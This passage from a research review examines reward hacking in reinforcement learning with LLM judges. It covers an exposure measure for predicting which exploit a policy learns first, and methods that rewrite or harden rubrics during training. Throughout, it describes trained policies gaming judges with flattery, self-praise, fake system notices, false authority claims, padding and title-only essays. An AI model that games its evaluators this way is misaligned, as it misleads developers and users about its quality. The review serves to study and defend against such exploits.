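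The developers recovered 81% of these losses without changing the judge, by training the policy to imitate an earlier version of itself. This also reversed some of the policy's gains, including about a quarter of its improvement in programming.

### Moved, reduced or removed

Policies most clearly found another way to score in two cases. With the bonus for short reasoning, the policy's reasoning no longer drifted in length, but it stopped reasoning altogether. With the critique reward, the policy no longer wrote too many critiques, but it repeated the ones it wrote. The policy trained against the panel of three judges also found a new exploit, learning errors that satisfied all three. With ProRubric, the exploit partly moved. Under the plain sum, naming an item without explaining it earned about a third as much as adding real but unrequested material. Under ProRubric, it earned only 6% as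 much. The policy's answers stayed long, but more of the added material had substance.

Grouping, whole-list rating, the appropriateness criterion and FORK all reduced the damage. The general criteria against padding, the halved response limit and the heavier weights hardly changed anything. FORK helped most, since its policy ended up better than the untrained model by the reference judgement, while every medical policy trained on a patched rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* was still less appropriate than the untrained model. The two studies used different models and tests, so their results aren't directly comparable.

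Penalties written during training can have mixed effects too. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model add penalties for habits that a reward model seemed to favour in counselling replies. Rare habits vanished within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end of training, and the list of active penalties tended to grow. Developers could prepare better if they knew in advance which exploit a policy would find, a problem that *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines.

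Only blind solving removed an exploit completely, and only for wrong answers to problems that the judge could solve. It stopped the reward from depending on how convincing the policy's explanation was. The one-sided length limit had a similar effect on a much smaller problem, because the policy no longer gained anything by shortening its reasoning further below the limit. The rubric patches couldn't separate the reward from the feature that the policy was varying, because their judges still had to read the whole answer and decide how much of it deserved credit.

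## Which exploit appears first, and which follows when it is closed?

A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge sometimes rewards it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, by three researchers at Columbia University, combines these two conditions in one number, called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share of them that use the exploit, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on that exploit. Their product is the average number of undeserved rewards the exploit produces per step at the start of training.

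Suppose a policy answers household questions, such as the one about the wine stain, and writes 256 responses per step. In some of its bad answers it flatters the user (exploit A), and in others it praises its own answer (exploit B).

| Exploit | Produced | Accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flattery | 2% | 50% | 2.56 |
| B: self-praise | 1.2% | 90% | 2.76 |
| B after a patch | 1.2% | 10% | 0.31 |

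Self-praise (B) has a narrow lead, so the policy should learn it first. The developer adds a warning that cuts the judge's acceptance of self-praise to 10%, and B's exposure falls to 0.31. Flattery now has the highest exposure, at 2.56, and earns only 7% fewer undeserved rewards than self-praise did before the warning.

### Predicting the first exploit

The Columbia researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on math problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the reference and supplied the only reward, while a hidden program recorded which answers were correct. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of exploit, including lone symbols, gibberish, bare claims of correctness, fake system notices, and stock openings with no solution after them.

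The original policy used these exploits in only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with exploits, a step they call seeding. Each kind of exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy. This let them vary how often the policy produced an exploit without changing how readily the judge accepted it.

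Before each run, the researchers estimated how often the model produced each exploit, using 4,000 sampled responses, and how often the judge accepted it, using 471 problems. The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each, with 256 responses per step. An exploit counted as having taken off once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

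This happened in 12 of the 36 runs. The researchers then did six runs with only two seeded exploits, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors pointed to different exploits, and four runs in which they blocked one exploit. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the first exploit to take off.

| Runs with exploitation | Exposure | Acceptance alone | Production alone |
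|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 runs with two seeded exploits | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 runs with one exploit blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first exploit was neither the most accepted nor the most common. One newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a lone symbol on 85% of problems, but the policy with this exploit in only 0.3% of its examples did not learn it.

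The false-positive rate alone is still a useful warning. Given one exploit that became common and one that didn't, it ranked the pair correctly 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. Exposure was most useful for predicting which of several dangerous exploits would come first. The 12 main runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent.

Exposure also predicted when an exploit took off. The number of steps before takeoff was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. By the time it took off, each exploit had collected between 234 and 804 rewards. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs, and the three runs with an unseeded policy had no exploitation.

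The researchers also retested the two judges from Huang and colleagues' study, in which fine-tuning made a judge more accurate but the judge then failed in training. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and an empty stock opening on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, which was the only run where the original's highest exposure passed 1.92.

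Both judges faced the same three starting policies, so a weaker policy can't explain why the original did better here. But the judges' prompts also differed, so the fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

### Why exploits took off only on hard prompts

All 12 main runs with exploitation used hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times, no exploit became common, even with an exposure as high as 9.4. Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of exploiting responses in both sets, so they were no stricter on easy prompts.

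The difference probably comes from the way GRPO compares responses within a group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An exploit gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only accepted response in its group, but only 0.54 if the judge also accepts five others. Early in training, the judges that were easier to fool accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard prompts and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard prompt as on an easy one. Most of this gap comes from subtracting the group's average, since it would still be more than twofold without dividing by the standard deviation.

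An exploit also has to score above average to spread. If the judge accepts it less often than the policy's other responses, it usually scores below its group's average, and training makes it rarer. In the invented example, the judge accepts flattery 50% of the time. Flattery would become more common on hard prompts, where the average acceptance rate is about 20%, and rarer on easy ones, where it is about 65%. Patched self-praise, at 10%, would become rarer on both. A patch can therefore work without blocking every instance of an exploit, as long as it lowers the exploit's acceptance rate below that of the policy's ordinary answers.

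The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, and no run separated the effect of source from that of difficulty. The mathematics of GRPO makes difficulty the more likely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Blocking one exploit

In the four blocking runs, the researchers repeated earlier runs with the same starting policy and judge, but a program rejected every response that used one chosen exploit. The judge graded the rest as before.

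In two of the runs, the researchers blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often. The policy had not been learning that exploit first, and the one that took off first was the same as in the original run. A developer who tests only the judge could easily make this mistake and block the exploit it accepts most often while the policy learns another.

In the other two runs, the researchers blocked the exploit that had originally taken off first. Another exploit then took off, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. They checked every 10 steps, so the smallest delay they could have detected was 10 steps.

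In one of these runs, the replacement was the exploit with the next-highest exposure. In the other, messages posing as system notices had the next-highest exposure, but the judge accepted them only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for ordinary responses, so they gained almost nothing. The replacement was instead a false claim of authority, which had ranked third.

When several exploits have similar exposure, patching the first should delay exploitation only briefly. In the invented example, self-praise would take off at about step 99, according to the formula the researchers fitted to their main runs. If self-praise were patched, flattery would take off at about step 107.

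The blocks simulated a perfect patch, and a real warning would miss some cases. But a warning can also be broader than a block. Several of the 14 exploits are variations on a claim that the answer is correct, and one instruction to ignore such claims might weaken all of them, though no run tested this.

The policy's preparation matters even more. The policy, which had only 1.5 billion parameters, had practised all 14 exploits before training, so it always had a replacement available. A policy without that practice might take far longer to find a second exploit, or never find one. The blocks were also in place from the first step, so the runs don't show what happens when a developer closes an exploit that already dominates and nearly every response starts to score zero.

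### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit but not later ones. In six of the Columbia runs, a second exploit rose rapidly after the first. In each case the judge accepted the second exploit more readily than the first, even though some of the second exploits had started with an exposure of only about 1.

The group average also explains this. Suppose the policy in the example comes to use flattery in nearly every response. The judge accepts half of the flattering answers, so the average acceptance in a group settles near 50%. Patched self-praise is still accepted less often than that. But an exploit that the judge accepts 80% of the time is now above the average, even if only 0.3% of responses used it at the start and its exposure was 0.6.

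An exploit that the judge accepts more often can replace the first one only if the policy still produces it occasionally. In one run, it had disappeared from the responses by the time it could have taken over, so the first exploit remained.

### Why self-praise came late

In the CHERRL experiments, Wang and colleagues studied the timing of exploits using biases they had planted. One judge gave each response a clean rubric score. A second judge checked for a particular feature, and responses with it received a bonus of 0.5. The feature was a set of favoured words, a rigid format, a warm or polite tone, or self-praise. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained either to follow instructions or to answer medical questions.

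Every feature earned the same bonus, so the differences in timing should depend mostly on the policy and the task. Wang and colleagues dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the biased reward had diverged from the clean reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses. Six of the eight runs reached that point.

| Task | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
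| Medical | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Favoured words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Favoured words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and weak responses during the first 60 steps. If 10% of good responses and 17% of weak ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be 0.54. A value near 1 means the feature was about equally common in both.

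The policy could easily write self-praise. It succeeded in 95% of attempts when Wang and colleagues asked for it directly, compared with 66% for the rigid format. Their explanation is that self-praise tended to appear in weak answers, which the clean part of the reward made rarer, so the policy had fewer chances to collect the bonus. A polite closing was as common in good answers as in weak ones, so the clean part of the reward did not make it rarer.

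*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in arithmetic. The checker wrongly accepted any response that contained a chosen phrase. A rare phrase spread during training if it tended to accompany correct answers, but faded and did no harm if it tended to accompany wrong ones. Common phrases that went with wrong answers caused performance to collapse.

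A theoretical result suggests how an exploit can stay rare for a long time and then spread. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a fixed judge that accepts or rejects each response. Let $h$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. In simplified notation, this share grows when

$$L + hD > 0$$

$L$ is positive if the changes that make correct answers more likely favour the exploit even more, and negative if they work against it. $D$ is never negative, and it is larger when correct answers and exploits push the policy's weights in less similar directions. With $L = -0.02$ and $D = 1$, the exploit shrinks while it makes up less than 2% of accepted responses and grows above 2%. $L$ and $D$ change during training, so an exploit that has been shrinking can begin to grow. This result applies only loosely to CHERRL, because its rewards are not all-or-nothing.

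The odds ratio can't fully explain how early a policy exploits a bias. Wang and colleagues repeated the medical run with favoured words and the instruction run with the format bias, using a smaller bonus and then a larger one. The favoured words had the lower odds ratio both times, yet the policy exploited them much earlier, at step 133 compared with 316 for the smaller bonus and at step 70 compared with 262 for the larger. This may be because the format was difficult to produce. The evidence is also limited to six onsets, each from a single run.

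No hacking appeared in the two remaining runs, one involving a warm tone in instruction-following and the other a rigid format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the policy to find in the time available.

### One run in sixteen

An unplanned case shows the same dependence on the policy. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs that combined four models with four reward mixtures. GPT-4o judged the factual questions. In a single run, with Qwen3-4B rewarded only for factual answers, the scores rose sharply after about 400 steps. At the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of this policy's answers to a separate quiz as correct, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. The policy had learned to use headings, bullet points and invented background sections.

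GPT-4o also favoured this layout in answers from other Qwen3-4B policies, which had never learned to use it. When Su reformatted those answers without changing their content, the policies' scores on the quiz rose by 11 to 17 percentage points.

Su then replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that asks only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because 15 of the 16 original runs didn't have the problem either.

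### Choosing what to patch

A developer who wants to patch the right exploit has to test the policy as well as the judge. This can take relatively few samples, since the Columbia researchers used 4,000 for each estimate, about 5% of the responses in one run. If an exploit appeared in none of them, its exposure was at most 0.19 with 95% confidence, far below the level at which any exploit began to spread rapidly.

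The developer should then patch every exploit with high exposure, because if only the leading one is closed, the next will replace it. Exploits that the judge accepts almost every time also deserve attention, even if fairly rare, because they can become dominant later. The threshold of 1.92 comes from one small policy, one type of task and one set of training settings, so other developers would need to find their own.

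After a patch, both factors need measuring again, because the new wording may change how the judge treats other exploits and the policy's behavior changes as it trains. The developer needs some independent labels for this, in addition to the judge's own scores. Moya and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from the training record alone which accepted responses are wrong, or even whether any are.

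Such a test covers only exploits someone has thought to list, and very rare ones are hard to measure. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, looked for ten kinds of coding exploit in a model it was fine-tuning on other exploits. About 10,000 attempts at the first checkpoint produced two of the ten kinds, once each. The more complicated kinds tended to appear later. A method for estimating the frequency of rare exploits from fewer samples gave figures 100 to 100,000 times too low early in training, but the trend in its estimates helped predict which exploits would become common.

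A wider check of the judge can help with exploits that aren't on the list. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested flawed checkers on prepared explanations of access-control decisions, some padded with irrelevant reasons. One checker did not penalise the padding. During training, the model being trained began to cite about eight factors where three were enough, and the checker's score rose to 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The test predicted the kind of failure but did not reliably predict its severity.

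Of the biases that Wang and colleagues planted, self-praise took longest to appear but did the most harm, so an exploit that appears late can be worse than one that appears early. The medical policy trained with that bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. The policy that exploited tone scored 43.2, and the one that exploited favoured words scored 44.4. Self-praise also did the most harm in instruction-following.

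A patch is hard to test when the exploit it targets appears late in training. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, a developer who tested a patch against self-praise for 300 steps would have seen no hacking with or without the patch.

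## Can the judge's instructions be rewritten automatically during training?

Some exploits take hundreds of training steps to appear, so a developer who patches a judge by hand has to keep watching the run. Several research groups instead use another language model, the rewriter, to read samples from the run and edit the judge's prompt or rubric while the policy trains. These systems differ in how often the rewriter runs, which responses it reads, and whether its edits are tested before the judge uses them.

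### One rubric, rewritten forty times

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, call their version Meta Policy Optimization. They trained Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model, to write argumentative essays. The judge was a Qwen2.5 model with 32 or 72 billion parameters, and the rewriter was one of the same two models. After every ten batches of 64 essays, the rubric went through four steps:

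1. The system draws a random sample of recent essays, along with their writing tasks, the judge's scores and the current rubric.
2. For each essay, the rewriter assesses whether the score was fair and whether the policy exploited a loophole.
3. The rewriter drafts a new rubric for each essay. It can add criteria, explain old ones in more detail, give examples and change the range of points.
4. It merges the drafts into a single rubric, which the judge uses from then on.

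The procedure has no test that a new rubric must pass before it takes effect. It ran 40 times during training.

GPT-4o then compared the finished policies' essays in pairs. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Each column comes from a separate set of comparisons.

| Judge's instructions | 32B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 794 | 889 |
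| Basic prompt, fixed | 984 | 1,111 |
| Prompt tuned by software, then fixed | 970 | 1,050 |
| Expert's prompt, fixed | 1,084 | 706 |
| Basic prompt, rewritten during training | 1,168 | 1,244 |

The rating of 706 comes from a run that failed because of reward hacking. The policy often wrote only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility", and the judge often gave it 4 or 5 points out of 5. Two repeats with a fixed random seed also failed. The runs with rewriting also produced title-only essays, essays in Chinese, and very short essays, but Kim and colleagues report that the rewriter detected these and changed the rubric to deal with them.

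This is good evidence that rewriting can close an exploit during a run. It does not show that rewriting was necessary, because the 72B judge did not cause a collapse with an unchanged basic prompt. The rewritten rubrics also had wider point ranges, and the policy trained on the raw total, so part of the gain could come from larger rewards rather than better criteria.

Rewriting also beat a prompt that people had refined over more than 60 earlier training runs, by 1,064 to 1,003 with the larger judge. Two other tasks had final checks that did not depend on a language model's preferences. Policies trained with rewriting matched people's verdicts on ethical dilemmas 68.6% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the fixed basic prompt, and solved 50.4% of mathematics problems, compared with 48.8%. Kim and colleagues suggest that a general rubric helps less in mathematics because each problem needs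 its own check.

### New criteria for every prompt

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, revise each prompt's rubric at every training step, starting from rubrics written by people. One example prompt is about how to test for carbon dioxide, and its rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about acids scores the same as one that doesn't.

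For each prompt, the system pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control model, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. The rewriter, OpenAI's o3-mini, looks for differences between the paired responses that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After it merges duplicates, about eight new criteria remain. The system keeps the original criteria throughout training but discards the added ones before the next step.

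The rewriter must base each new criterion on something present in one of the responses, not on its own knowledge. This limits invented criteria, but it also prevents the method from catching a fault that both responses share. For example, if every answer about removing a wine stain leaves out the soaking step, comparing the answers won't reveal the omission.

Rezaei and colleagues justify the additions with a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training. Let $g$ be the average push that the rubric's reward gives the policy's weights, and $g_{\text{true}}$ the push that a complete rubric would give. Then

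$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g\| \leq S \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{missing}} |w_k|$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of a missing criterion and $S$ measures how strongly the policy's weights respond to a typical sample. Each correct addition lowers the limit. But by the same argument, a criterion that doesn't belong in the rubric raises the limit by its own weight, so the guarantee is only as good as the rewriter's judgement.

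The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on general requests. The first column is the score on held-out prompts with human-written rubrics. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to a reference model's.

| Reward | Held-out rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
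| Human rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| With criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The last row uses the previous step's policy as the control. Having the rewriter compare pairs of responses worked better than showing it one response at a time, by 6.9 points on AlpacaEval and 5.4 on Arena-Hard. The gain over the fixed human rubric on AlpacaEval was 8.6 points, but only 2.4 after adjusting for length. The policy evidently still won comparisons through length, even though one of the new criteria was that a response avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". On expert science questions, the held-out score rose from 39.2 to 41.5.

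### Keeping the criteria that separate responses

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to research reports, training an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long answers with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 used search results to write a few permanent criteria for each question. During training, GPT-4.1 read all the responses in a group, including what their searches had found, and proposed more criteria.

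Some of these additions reward a strength that the rubric had missed, and others penalise a bad habit. Shao and colleagues describe, as an illustration, a policy that copies passages word for word from its sources so that its citations look precise, which a negative criterion can penalise. They do not measure how often the policy copied before and after the criterion was added.

Unlike the two earlier systems, this one tests its criteria by having the judge apply each one to the group's responses. It deletes any criterion on which all the responses score the same, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps a fixed number from the top.

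This test favours criteria that distinguish between responses, which GRPO needs, but it can discard a useful safeguard. Suppose the policy writes eight wine-stain answers, of which four mention the soak and one praises itself. The soak criterion has a standard deviation of 0.50 and the criterion against self-praise has one of 0.33, so the system drops the self-praise criterion first if space is short. If the policy stops praising itself, that criterion no longer separates any answers and the system deletes it, so self-praise can return. The system also deletes it if all eight answers praise themselves. The rewriter can propose the criterion again, but the system would apply the same test.

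Shao and colleagues compared this method with training on the permanent criteria alone. Without the evolving criteria, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. The full training run raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the benefit probably came from training on a good rubric rather than from the evolving criteria. Basing rubrics on search results also helped. In shorter runs with fixed criteria, the average was 56.7 with search-based rubrics, 55.6 with rubrics written without a search, and 54.8 with one general rubric.

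The rewriter didn't have to be stronger than the policy. The policy was trained from Qwen3-8B, and when Qwen3-8B also served as both judge and rewriter, the policy reached 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models.

Rewriting the judge's instructions on a fixed schedule may waste much of the work, since most meaningful changes in Kim and colleagues' essay runs came in the first five to ten rewrites. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a system that times updates to the rubric writer by checking how well the current reward still separates responses.

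### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* varies the rubric during training without a rewriter. At each training step, it ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria but always keeps at least three. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

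On average, this leaves the direction of training unchanged, because every criterion is equally likely to go. What it changes is the noise. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between a response's result on criterion $k$ and the group's average, and $f$ the share of criteria hidden. The response's lead over the group, before GRPO rescales it, has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

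Suppose one response leads by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With half the criteria hidden, both lead by 2 points on average. But the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the reward for the single-criterion trick is less steady. The researchers present this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism. The same reasoning suggests that hiding half the criteria offers little protection if self-praise misleads the judge on all of them.

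The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge on separate benchmarks. The results here are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and field | Full rubric | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
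| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the hacking but did not stop it. In science, the 8B policy's reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. The peaks were close, at 67.5 with the full rubric and 69.8 with dropout in science, and 31.2 and 31.5 in medicine. A developer who can run a reference judge and stops training at the peak would therefore get a policy nearly as good without dropout. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

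Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement three times, hiding half the criteria independently removes all three copies only about one time in eight. Hiding similar criteria as a block removes all three half the time, and this approach gave better reference scores in both fields at every size.

The researchers also tried the reverse, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which a group's responses differ. Its reference score in medicine was 27.0, below the 28.2 for the unchanged rubric, and the judge gave more false credit. They suspect that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. If so, *DR Tulu*'s ranking could carry a similar risk, because it also favours criteria on which responses differ. Its permanent criteria and constant additions may offset this.

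### Attacking the rubric before training starts

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for loopholes in advance. One model writes a rubric, and an attacker tries to write a bad response that meets every criterion. If a rubric for a question about France checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital, the attacker can add that Paris is in Asia and still get full marks.

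An attack counts only if the judge gives the response full marks and a separate quality judge confirms that the fault is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the new text catches the fault without damaging valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds but stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

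Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, and counted how often the rubric scored that one higher. Accuracy rose from 70.1% for the first drafts to 77.1% after repair, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. On one of the benchmarks, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

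The written attacks were essential. When the attacker only described possible faults and the repair model acted on those descriptions, accuracy reached 71.7%. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 69.1%, which was worse than with no repair. The researchers suspect that fixes for imagined faults make the judge penalise good answers. This matters for systems such as Meta Policy Optimization, which apply the rewriter's criticisms without first testing them against written attacks.

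Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts. Compared with unrepaired rubrics, repaired ones raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 18.2% to 24.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 30.2% to 33.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 41.7% to 42.4% for Qwen3-4B. The gain was small for the policy that started out strongest.

Because the rubric is final before training begins, its scores stay comparable throughout the run. But the attacker has to predict what the policy will do. The Columbia experiments showed that the exploit that spreads depends on what the policy already tends to write, and the attacker may produce quite different exploits.

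### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

Rubric-ARM combines the two kinds of repair by improving both the judge's text and its weights. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, start with two copies of Qwen3-8B. One learns to write a rubric for a prompt, and the other learns to compare two responses using that rubric. Both first imitate examples and then take turns:

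1. The rubric writer stays fixed and writes one rubric per prompt. The judge trains with GRPO on these rubrics and earns a reward when it picks the response that people preferred, plus a bonus for discussing every criterion in the required format.
2. The judge stays fixed, and the rubric writer trains. It earns a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the preferred response and 0 otherwise.

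Training starts with the judge because the rubric writer's training signal is noisier. A wrong verdict may come from a bad rubric or from the judge's own mistake, and different rubrics for the same prompt vary in how much they help. Training the judge on a stored rubric removes the variation between rubrics. Xu and colleagues prove that the judge's updates vary less than the writer's, assuming the writer's updates are not much smaller to begin with.

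The pair gained an average of 4.7% on tests of judges. In one ablation, shuffling the order of the two responses during the judge's training greatly reduced position bias.

RubricArmor gave every method's rubrics to the same outside judge, GPT-4.1-mini, so its comparison isolates the rubric writer. The judge's accuracy was 68.5% with rubrics from Rubric-ARM and 68.0% with rubrics from Rubric-RM, an earlier writer that had only imitated examples. Alternating training therefore seems to have done little to make the rubrics more useful to judges in general. Most of the gain may come from the new weights of the judge trained with the writer, or from rubrics that suit that particular judge. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rubric-ARM, because its writer learned to help a judge compare two responses, while GPT-4.1-mini scored them one at a time.

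A rubric writer can also improve without any change to the judge. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* reports that a frozen judge with only 0.6 billion parameters can provide a useful training signal, as long as the rubric writer keeps learning.

Both methods reward a rubric for picking the right winner, whether or not it describes the task well. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) measures these two qualities separately. If people in the training data tended to prefer longer answers, a criterion that favours thorough coverage would often pick their choice, even for a request that needs one sentence. Rubric-ARM would then teach both models this bias. It also finishes training them before policy training starts, so neither model learns from tricks that the policy finds later.

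### When the rewriter has blind spots

A rewriter can only fix faults it detects. In Kim and colleagues' essay runs, a larger rewriter raised the rating by 32 points with the small judge and by 52 with the large one. A larger judge raised it by 12 points with the small rewriter and by 32 with the large one. These figures suggest that the rewriter's size mattered most, although Kim and colleagues conclude that the judge's did.

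Using one model for several roles makes its blind spots harder to find. In RubricArmor's main tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubric, attacked it, confirmed the faults and approved the repairs. If the model classifies a false statement as true, it may write that statement into a criterion and then approve the result. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can carry over into the rubric.

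The rewriter also needs to evaluate the response as a whole. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, leading models preferred the trained policy's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers when they judged without it. A rewriter that checks only whether the judge applied the criteria correctly would have found little to change.

None of the comparisons above deliberately introduces a fault that the rewriter is known to miss. They show that rewriting helps on average, but they don't test how a policy behaves once the only exploits that still increase its reward are ones the rewriter can't detect.

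### Reading progress when the reward moves

Suppose an answer about removing a wine stain earns 7 points out of 10, and the rewriter adds a 5-point criterion against recommending heat. If the answer never mentions heat, its score rises from 7/10 (0.70) to 12/15 (0.80). If it recommends a hot radiator, its score falls to 7/15 (0.47). In both cases the score changes though the answer doesn't, so a jump in the reward curve when the rubric changes is not evidence that the policy has changed.

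This can mislead the people watching the run, as a change of judge can. It can also cause errors in software that selects prompts by score, such as the rule that kept Wahi's prompt after the prompt had lost its rubric.

Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring 1,000 test essays from different stages of training with seven versions of the rubric. Under each version, scores generally rose as training went on. Later versions scored the same essays lower, as one would expect of a stricter rubric. This comparison separates the policy's progress from changes in the rubric, but it can't detect a bias the judge has under every version. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark results.

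An outside judge is therefore more important with a moving rubric than with a fixed one. The table shows what each study used.

| System | Judge in training | Rewriter | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Policy Optimization | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o; human labels for ethics and known answers for mathematics |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | GPT-4.1-mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro on held-out prompts; public benchmarks |
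| *DR Tulu* | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | Benchmarks with rubrics that people wrote or checked |
| *Rubric Dropout* | GPT-4o-mini | None | Claude Sonnet 4.6 every 20 steps |
| RubricArmor | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1 |

The check on RubricArmor's policies is the least independent, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini come from the same family and may share biases. *Rubric Dropout*'s check is the most informative about reward hacking, because it is repeated regularly and shows when the reference score starts to fall. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the policy's errors while keeping the original rubric's requirements. Its check uses a panel of three stronger judges on a separate test set.

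Even a judge from another company may not be neutral if it helped to write the instructions. Kim and colleagues trained one policy to summarise legislation with a fixed prompt and another with rewriting. GPT-4o had helped to tune the fixed prompt, and it preferred that policy by 1,149 to 1,079, although the other policy's summaries shared more wording with summaries written by people. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was biased towards the policy whose rubric it had helped to write, but they did not test this.

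*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a system that writes new criteria for each set of responses as the policy changes. A model trained this way now answers tens of millions of search requests a day in the Chinese messaging app WeChat, and its developers report gains on their main usage measures. These measures provide another kind of check because they reflect what users do rather than what a judge prefers, although users can also be drawn to answers that merely look thorough.
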